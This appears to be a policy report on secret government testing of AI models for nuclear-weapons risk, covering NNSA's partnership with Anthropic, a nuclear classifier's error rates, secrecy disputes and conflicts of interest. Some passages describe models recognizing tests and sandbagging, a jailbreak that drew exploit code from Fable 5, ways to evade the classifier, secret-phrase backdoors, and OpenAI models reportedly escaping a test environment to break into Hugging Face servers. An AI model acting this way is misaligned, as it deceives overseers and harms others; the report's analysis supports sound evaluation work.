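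Weak elicitation is harder to see because the model appears to be trying. Anthropic reported that, on one AI research task, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (software that organizes a model's work and gives it tools) as with the company's standard one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) also found that questions chosen to bring out a particular skill in one model could perform little better than chance on others. A laboratory that reuses last year's prompts could therefore underrate this year's model.

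Testers can look for weak elicitation by plotting the model's score against the hours they have spent improving their prompts and tools. If the last 20 hours raised the score from 40 to 50 percent, the model can probably score higher still. A plateau in the score is more reassuring, though the testers may just have run out of ideas.

The tested version may also differ from the one the developer releases. Anthropic tests snapshots from different points in training and has found some stronger on weapons questions and others on cyber tasks. Because red teaming and uplift trials take a long time, it ran them for Opus 4.6 on an earlier snapshot, then compared that snapshot with the released model on automated tests. A laboratory can make the same comparison with unclassified questions. If the released model scores clearly higher, the classified result is out of date.

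A model may also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 89 percent of the time, and the weakest models about 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

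A model can recognize a test without cheating on it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior. Still, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside tester declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model so often said that it was being tested. That evaluation concerned how the model chose to behave rather than what it knew. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1.

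Few real users would ask a detailed question about warheads, so a model may recognize one as a test. This gives nuclear testers particular reason to check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A sandbagging model might score lower on dangerous questions than on harmless ones of equal difficulty, but so might a model whose public training texts contained fewer of the dangerous answers. A better check is to ask the same question twice, once as an exam item and once within ordinary-looking work. Testers can also fine-tune the model briefly on problems to see whether its score rises sharply. These problems need to be unclassified, because fine-tuning on secret answers would put nuclear secrets into the model's weights.

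Graders can mistake public knowledge for uplift. A weapons designer who sees a correct classified fact in a transcript may give the answer a high score, even if the fact has been on a public website for years. Designers who learned the subject from secret reports may not know what an outsider can find. A control group would reveal the mistake, because its members would find the same fact without the model. Without a control group, a librarian with a security clearance could search for the fact, preferably in an offline collection of public documents, since typing it into a search engine might expose the secret.

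### What is public about NNSA's method

Anthropic and NNSA have described their partnership in general terms, but neither has published a test plan.

| Part of the test | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nuclear and radiological risks, including help with developing weapons | The actors, goals and stages |
| Testers | NNSA staff, in a secure environment | Their number, specialties and skill with AI |
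| Models | Claude 3 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet in the pilot | Whether NNSA had versions with reduced safeguards, and what tools they could use |
| Format | A year of red teaming, then further evaluations | Whether NNSA also used fixed questions or uplift trials |
| Grading | NNSA produces "high-level metrics" | The comparison, the scale and the score that would cause concern |

The word "metrics" in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 suggests that NNSA scores the models in some way instead of only collecting alarming transcripts. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 about the need to test "AI's ability to generate outputs" that might represent nuclear or radiological risks, which would fit either red teaming or a question set. Neither source mentions a control group, so outsiders can't tell whether NNSA has measured uplift or only how much the models know.

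The best-documented part of the work is a check on Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA confirmed whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process. This did not require NNSA to reveal its secrets or Anthropic to hand over users' conversations. The check tests whether the classifier recognizes dangerous conversations, which is separate from how much the model itself knows about nuclear weapons.

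Anthropic does not test its models for nuclear risks itself. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes tests of the model's nuclear capabilities that used no classified information, and OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help someone develop a nuclear weapon. But OpenAI also said that it could not assess some steps of weapons development and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Department of Energy.

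The public record also does not show which recent models NNSA has tested. In February 2026 Anthropic said the partnership was continuing, but its September card for Mythos 5.1 has no section on nuclear risk.

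## What developers and the public learn from secret tests

A classified test gives the laboratory transcripts, grades and its experts' opinions, which almost nobody at the model's developer may read. The developer can act only on what a classification reviewer releases. The public usually gets less and has to judge it without seeing the evidence.

### Turning a secret finding into a usable one

NNSA has not published its procedure for reporting AI test results, but DOE's general practice for classified documents suggests how it works. A member of the test team writes a version of the findings without the secrets. A trained reviewer checks the draft against classification guides, which list which facts about a subject are secret, and removes anything that would reveal a secret, either alone or combined with other information. The company then receives what is left, perhaps with limits on who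 else may see it.

The cleared version could be a score, a summary or a list of warning signs.

| What the reviewer clears | What the developer can do with it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| A score or verdict | Delay a release or tighten safeguards in general | Little, unless someone can match it to the transcripts |
| A summary by topic | Concentrate filters and retraining on the worrying subjects | Which subjects the model is good at |
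| A list of warning signs | Build a filter that spots similar conversations | What weapons scientists watch for in a questioner |

A score is easy to clear for release but hard to act on. If a new model scores 60 on a secret test where its predecessor scored 30, the company knows to be more careful. But its engineers cannot tell whether the model has improved at general physics, which customers pay for, or at something that hardly anyone outside a weapons program needs. They could respond only with broad restrictions, such as blocking every detailed nuclear question.

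Warning signs are more useful because they concern the person asking rather than the correct answer, so NNSA can describe a suspicious conversation without revealing whether the model's replies were right.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used a list of this kind to build a nuclear classifier that labels conversations as they happen. According to Anthropic, NNSA designed the list to separate conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list for staff who mostly have no clearances, so it presumably contains no Restricted Data.

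The two sides tested the classifier on artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign, so that neither had to share secrets or user conversations with the other. They used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. News reports, including one by Axios, led with the 96 percent figure, which is the least informative of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts in the test.

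Readers can calculate the share of concerning prompts in the test from the published percentages. The classifier missed 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and made no other errors. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, the overall error rate is 0.052 × *p*. That rate was 3.8 percent, so *p* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73 percent. In a set of 300 prompts, roughly 219 would have been concerning and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have been about 73 percent accurate on the same test.

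The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it rests on only about 80 benign prompts. A true false-positive rate of 3.7 percent would still produce no false alarms in 80 prompts about 5 percent of the time (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). With 95 percent confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above that. The detection rate is better established, with a plausible range of roughly 91 to 97 percent based on about 219 concerning prompts.

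A false-positive rate of 3.7 percent would matter a great deal, because most people who discuss nuclear subjects are students, patients, engineers or readers of the news. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare but has not published a count, so the following figures are invented. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations are concerning. At the measured detection rate, the classifier would catch nine or 10 of those.

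| False-positive rate | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are truly concerning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 percent, the highest rate the test allows | 3,700 | About 1 in 390 |
| 0.1 percent | 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.01 percent | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

Anthropic would need about 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01 percent. NNSA's experts could not check that many by hand, but they could label a few hundred difficult cases while Anthropic estimated the rate from ordinary traffic, where it can read flagged conversations under its own privacy rules.

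The classifier produced false alarms in real use. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, reviewed flagged conversations in groups and classified these as harmless. Anthropic has not said how many false alarms there were.

A second stage can make even a poor false-positive rate tolerable. In the worst case in the table, a second system that cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the real ones would leave about 37 harmless conversations and eight or nine concerning ones, few enough that a small team could read them all. But each extra stage can throw out a real warning, and Anthropic has published no error rate for the two systems together.

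The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is weaker. In a routine exercise, Anthropic's red teamers sent Claude deliberately alarming prompts without knowing that the classifier was on, and it flagged them. This was a fair blind test, but the cases were easy. A capable smuggler or foreign engineer would describe the work as something else, split it across several accounts, or ask only for the mathematics. The artificial prompts probably contained few such disguises, since Anthropic says they were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges.

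The classifier also monitored only part of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it. If it checked one conversation in 10 (another invented figure), it could catch at most 9.5 percent of concerning conversations. Someone who tried many times would be more likely to trigger it, unless the same disguise worked every time.

If a chatbot refused one narrow kind of question but answered all the similar ones, a patient user could work out exactly which questions were blocked and guess what information the refusals protected. A monitor that alerts only the company avoids giving users these clues, but it also lets the answer through.

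### Whether other developers use it

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. Neither the announcement nor FedScoop's report names a company that had done so. Another developer would have to fit the classifier to its own products, whose users may ask different questions and write in different languages. It would probably also want to work directly with NNSA, to get updated indicators and have someone check the labels.

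The developers that have published the most about nuclear risk did their tests without secret knowledge. The public details of Amazon's trial with Nemesys Insights include the number of participants and the rule for deciding what counted as a worrying gain. OpenAI published a verdict on o1 and admitted that it could not assess some steps. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangers it tests for. It kept chemical and biological weapons among the risks it tracks for every major model and moved nuclear and radiological risk to a list of subjects for further research. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a single threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a verdict under it does not show how much of the evidence concerned nuclear weapons.

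### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has had the closest known access to secret nuclear testing, but it publishes none of the results. Its system cards for the Claude 4 models, from May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describe the same arrangement, in which the company relies on NNSA and runs no nuclear tests itself. The Opus 4.6 card has about 12 pages on biological tests and one paragraph on nuclear ones.

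In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its higher threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Readers can follow the biological part of that conclusion through thresholds, scores and expert comments, but for the nuclear part they have only Anthropic's statement that an agency it cannot quote gave it some metrics.

Anthropic then dropped nuclear weapons from its thresholds. In May 2025, the thresholds still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Later in the month that it released Opus 4.6, the company adopted a new version of its policy for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. The summaries of the cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 discuss the same two risks, as does the weapons section of the September card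 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Chemical weapons, by contrast, have received more attention. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own for Opus 4.6, but its September card included ratings from chemistry experts.

Anthropic explains the policy's other main changes in its introduction but does not mention this one, and it gives no reason in the weapons section of the September card either. One plausible explanation is that a company cannot sensibly promise to act at a threshold it cannot measure. Another is that Anthropic came to share the view that nuclear material, not knowledge, is the main obstacle. The government's break with the company in early 2026 may also have interrupted the tests, which would leave Anthropic with no results to report in later cards.

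The omission does not prove that NNSA has stopped testing Claude. Anthropic now puts its full risk assessment in separate reports every three to six months, and system cards mainly cover what is new about a model. The policy also has a threshold for AI that could automate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development, which could include nuclear weapons. However, the company's tests for that threshold currently focus on AI research.

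The change does affect what Anthropic has promised. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company has committed to keeping certain protections, including classifiers, once a model reaches the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The policy has no such commitment for nuclear weapons, so Anthropic could switch off the nuclear classifier without breaking the policy, and outsiders might not notice.

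Publication lets outsiders challenge a developer's conclusions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines Anthropic's reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher chemical and biological threshold. The reviewers could trace when the company introduced each automated test, and they found that the newest task for that threshold dated from May 2026. Nobody could write such a review of the nuclear tests, because Anthropic and NNSA have published neither the tests nor a verdict.

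### The objection that nobody can check

Critics have questioned whether the nuclear partnership achieves anything. Gault's (2025) WIRED article, *Anthropic Has a Plan*, presented the views of Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies. According to the institute's summary of the article, also titled *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Khlaaf considers the company's promise "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier has nothing to protect.

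A model may be able to reveal secrets without having seen secret documents, although Khlaaf is right that it cannot recite a document it has never seen. Howard Morland had no secret documents, but he assembled much of a secret from public sources and interviews. A model that is good at physics may be able to work out a detail missing from its training data, and the data may already include secrets leaked on public websites. A classifier could be useful even if the model knew no secrets, because it can flag a person trying to build a weapon with ordinary engineering help.

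Khlaaf's objection about evidence is harder to answer. At least three explanations are consistent with what Anthropic and NNSA have published. NNSA may have found that Claude gave dangerous answers, which made the classifier necessary. It may have found nothing worrying and helped with the classifier as a precaution. Or its testers may have been poor at elicitation and missed a real danger. In each case, the partners would probably have announced the same classifier with the same 96 percent figure.

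A developer's decision to release a model could give outsiders some indirect evidence about its safety, but only if they know how the developer responds to bad test results. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous and that the laboratory would certainly detect the danger. If the developer would hold back a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, the model's release should lower the outsider's estimate to about 2 percent. If the developer would release the model whatever the laboratory found, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. When the method, the result and the developer's rule for acting on it are all secret, the announcement of a completed test provides very little evidence to anyone who does not already trust both parties.

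Secrecy has also spread to testing that involves no weapon designs. In June 2026, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government set up a new process under Trump's order on testing models' cyber skills. The site is little known, and its claim that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations is doubtful, because NIST had described that many as completed, some of them on unreleased models. If the order was real, the public lost some of the only government test results it could read.

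### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The main legal challenge to this secrecy concerns the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, which officials finished at the start of August 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access. The largest developers therefore had information about the rules that their smaller competitors lacked.

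Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) names two White House offices, the Treasury and a Commerce Department bureau, but not DOE or NNSA. The group wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the criteria for access. It says it is not seeking classified information, including the secret benchmarks.

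The group argues that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. It adds that delay defeats the purpose of disclosure, because the government applies the framework again with each new model. As a contrast, the complaint cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report and two outside research groups had published their own analysis based on some 1,300 transcripts, so other developers could learn from both.

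In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement reached in the case that month. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's October 30 letter and its index of the 30 records it found, which total 60 pages.

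| Withheld record | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24, which the government cites for its legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation |
| 28 messages telling AI companies who the trusted partners are | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

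The national security claim is hard to reconcile with an earlier White House statement. In August an official told reporters that the framework was not classified, adding "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information. But officials may classify a document after somebody requests it, under stricter rules, so the two positions could both be true. A judge could ask the government to explain when and why it classified the framework. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the withheld records by early November.

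Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would reveal little about the nuclear testing of AI models, because the framework concerns a different program and the Atomic Energy Act gives the government a separate reason to withhold Restricted Data. A request to NNSA for unclassified facts, such as the names of the models it has tested and the dates, would have a better chance, but several new models might come out before NNSA answered. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025 and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

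### The case for keeping results secret

NNSA and Anthropic can reasonably reply that without secret tests there may be no expert tests at all. Firstpost reported in 2024 that Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, said federal agencies had unique expertise for judging these risks. That expertise is largely information that the experts cannot legally publish. If they had to publish their grading, they could not use that information, and their tests would be no better than a company's own.

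Publishing results could also do harm. If a report showed that one model answers questions about a certain production step unusually well, a weapons program would know which product to buy. Published questions would reveal what the laboratories consider difficult, and developers might accidentally train their next models on them. These dangers are greatest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. A secret test can still protect the public if it leads the developer to fix a problem.

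This is a good reason to keep questions, answers and detailed scores secret, but a much weaker reason to keep everything secret. An enemy would gain almost nothing from learning that NNSA tested a certain version of Claude for six weeks, had a reduced-safeguard copy, and compared the answers with what people could find by searching. Those facts would help outsiders judge whether the test could have found a danger. Anthropic seems to have expected more openness at first. Firstpost reported that the company planned to share the pilot's results with scientific laboratories and other organizations. By February 2026, its stated practice was not to publish them.

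### Partial remedies

Three reforms could make secret results easier to trust without revealing weapon designs. The assessments in this table are judgments, because nobody has tried all three on AI tests.

| Remedy | What it would show | What would still rest on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Whether the test was capable of finding a danger | Whether the secret questions were good and the grading correct |
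| Cleared outside reviewers | Whether other experts agree with the questions, grades and conclusion | Whether the reviewers are independent and candid |
| Reports to Congress | Whether the program has money, staff and models to test, and whether officials act on the results | The technical quality, unless lawmakers have expert help |

Publishing test methods would be the quickest way to tell developers and the public more. After each test, NNSA could release a page giving the model version, the dates, the hours spent on elicitation, the number of graders, the kind of comparison and the safeguards in place. A reviewer would have to clear the page, but could reuse most of the decisions for the next model.

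NNSA could also show that it had not moved the threshold after seeing the results. Before the test, it could write down its plan and publish only a hash of the file. A cleared reviewer could later recalculate the hash and confirm that the laboratory had followed the original plan. The file would need to include some random text so that nobody could guess the plan and check the guess against the hash.

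The most developed proposal for outside reviewers comes from Mingyan (Iris) Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers to assess the government's classified cyber benchmarks. The centers are nonprofits that do long-term research for agencies. Liu's examples include MITRE's national security center and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense but considers both manageable.

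The proposal would need changes before it could work for nuclear tests. A center with excellent cybersecurity staff may have nobody who can judge an answer about warhead design. The people who can are mostly at the weapons laboratories, which are themselves federally funded research centers. Livermore could recheck a sample of Los Alamos's grades. If it reread 60 randomly chosen transcripts and found no serious disagreement, the true rate of such disagreements would probably be below 5 percent. The laboratories have long criticized each other's weapons work, but NNSA pays for both, so the check would be better at catching technical mistakes than the effects of government pressure.

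A panel of academics with Q clearances would be more independent. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on secret technical questions, is a precedent. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' studies of how plutonium ages in warheads. It published an unclassified summary concluding that most of the plutonium components would last at least 100 years. The public could not check the data, but it learned that experts outside the laboratories had done so. A similar panel could review NNSA's AI tests once a year and publish a few pages.

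Reviewers hired by a developer could not judge a classified test without government help. Under its new policy, Anthropic plans to give outside reviewers versions of its risk reports with almost nothing removed, though it would still remove what the law forbids it to share. But NNSA gives Anthropic only general metrics, so even access to everything the company knows about Claude's nuclear abilities would not be enough to judge the test.

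Congress has more power than any outside reviewer because it can demand documents and withhold money. NSM-25 required a yearly report on the tests, but only to the president, and Trump rescinded the memorandum in 2026. Congress could require a similar report by law, with a classified version for the committees that oversee NNSA and an unclassified summary for everyone else. Few members could evaluate a dispute about elicitation or plutonium chemistry, but the Government Accountability Office could help. It has cleared staff who already audit NNSA's weapons programs, and it releases public versions of many of its classified reports.

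## Political disputes and conflicts of interest

A laboratory can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the test, even if it has a signed agreement, an approved computer, cleared staff and a good test plan. In 2026, a dispute over how the military could use Claude interrupted NNSA's work with Anthropic, the best-documented classified testing of a frontier model.

### The February 2026 order

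The Pentagon had been using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with the company on February 24 and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later remarked that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

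In a social media post about an hour before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from military systems within 180 days.

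NNSA responded almost at once. Court records show that it told its teams to "pause work" that it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. On March 6, Salem quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

A stop-work order normally suspends a contract without ending it. Under the usual federal clause, the agency has 90 days to cancel the order or end the work, unless both sides agree to more time. NNSA could therefore have resumed the work later. But it does not seem to have used the six-month phase-out, which would have been long enough to finish a test already under way.

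### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and a designation under the military's own procurement law | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
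| Early ruling | March 26: blocked all three actions | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. It also rejected the fear of sabotage, because undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot view, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has installed it.

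The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk. In April, the same court had weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued on November 20 that the full court probably would, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

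NNSA is part of DOE, so the Pentagon's designation does not directly prevent it from testing Claude. But the weapons laboratories do a lot of research for the military and may have to keep Claude out of those projects. Trump's order had stopped NNSA's work, but the California court blocked the order in March, after less than four weeks. The injunction left agencies free to take any lawful step that had been open to them before the order, so NNSA could resume testing or decide for its own reasons not to.

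### What happened to NNSA's tests

NNSA almost certainly paused its testing of Claude in early March 2026. Testing a model requires using it, so the instruction to pause, as worded, covered the tests, and the court's account mentions no exception. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has said publicly whether the tests resumed.

Relations had improved by April, when Anthropic's chief executive held talks at the White House about working together on Mythos, a new model with strong cyber capabilities. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. By June, CAISI was testing Anthropic's safeguards, even though other offices in the Commerce Department had removed the company's products in March.

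The evidence that NNSA had not resumed testing is mostly a lack of public mention. When Anthropic described its work with the government at the end of June, it named four departments and White House offices and "relevant national security agencies", but not DOE. Its later system cards contain no nuclear results, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic had dropped nuclear weapons from its own risk thresholds in February. NNSA could also have resumed testing without announcing it, since it had never published a schedule.

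Even a short break in testing can leave several models untested. By the end of June, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, the first Mythos model, and its successors Mythos 5 and Fable 5. No public source shows that NNSA tested any of them. If NNSA resumed testing in July with the newest model, it might reasonably have skipped the others, although some were still available.

### Buying a model and testing it

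Distrust of a developer is a sensible reason for a government agency not to buy its model, because a buyer pays the developer, relies on the model's answers, and may build important systems around it. An agency can test a model without relying on it, and distrust of the developer makes the test more useful. A city that stopped buying buses from a manufacturer because of bad brakes would still want its inspectors to examine the ones on its roads.

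Trump's order made no such distinction. It covered "all use" of Anthropic's technology, and Trump added that the government would "not do business with them again". A cautious official was unlikely to conclude that red-teaming could continue, especially when the president was threatening the company with "major civil and criminal consequences".

The Pentagon's own reasons for the ban were arguments for more testing. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which testers can look for. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluate each new version of Claude before they deploy it. The government's record did not explain why those evaluations would fail to find a backdoor. They might well fail, because a capable saboteur could design a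 backdoor to respond only to a secret phrase. That risk would justify keeping Claude out of weapons systems, but not ending tests of what it tells the public.

In other cases, the government has tested models while restricting their use. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, months after parts of the Commerce Department had reportedly banned DeepSeek from staff devices. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so CAISI did not need the company's help. A ban on dealing with Anthropic harms testing more, because NNSA depends on the company for access to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

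Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, allows exceptions for test and evaluation arrangements, which the February order did not. But an agency head has to grant each exception, and few may be eager to do so after March 2026.

### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic's next dispute with the government was more closely related to testing. On June 9 it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

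Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, so it does not appear to have come from a government test. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the day before the order.

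According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours red teaming Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release. An administration official replied that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

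Both statements could be true, since Anthropic had said at Fable 5's launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak was real but added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot compare the two sides' evidence because the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

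Testing played a clearer part in restoring access. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI then tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" on June 26. The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the usual term for the risk that a controlled product will reach the wrong people.

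A White House official told Axios that the June action had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute, but the two could have affected a laboratory in similar ways. Testers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's ordinary service would have lost access for nearly three weeks. A copy on a laboratory's own computer would have kept running, but Anthropic's foreign engineers could not have worked on the model to help fix a problem.

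### Laboratories as customers and evaluators

Political pressure can stop a test, and commercial ties could distort one that goes ahead, because the laboratories that test AI models for danger also depend on them for ordinary work. Anthropic says that Livermore uses Claude for work including research on nuclear deterrence. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reported that Claude was also available at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer.

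The Genesis Mission, the AI science program that Trump put under DOE, makes these ties closer. DOE is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI models and agents that can help scientists form hypotheses, plan experiments and analyze results. In December 2025, DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations to work on the program, including all five developers whose testing agreements CAISI has announced (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI).

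The companies treat testing and sales as parts of one relationship. In its announcement about the Genesis Mission, Anthropic listed both the nuclear classifier it built with NNSA and the introduction of Claude at Livermore as past projects with DOE. It also said it hoped to expand its arrangements with the department.

Critics of such arrangements can cite a good precedent from DOE's own history. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Many people came to doubt that it could do both honestly. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave research and promotion to an agency that soon became part of DOE. DOE is in a similar position when it promotes AI through the Genesis Mission and also tests AI for danger, although it cannot license models.

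A conflict of interest can affect grades even when the graders are honest. Suppose a physicist who uses a model every day to write simulation code has to grade one of its answers, which falls between "somewhat useful" and "dangerous". A "dangerous" grade might lead to months of restrictions on a tool that the physicist's colleagues need. The physicist's managers may have promised results to the Genesis Mission, and the developer may be lending engineers to the laboratory. Any of these pressures could influence a close decision, and the physicist might not notice.

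Developers can also make government testers dependent on them by helping with the tests. In June 2026 Anthropic promised government testers early access, its own technical staff and "a significant compute allocation". This help would probably improve the tests, but a program that ran on a developer's computers would be hard to continue without the developer's goodwill.

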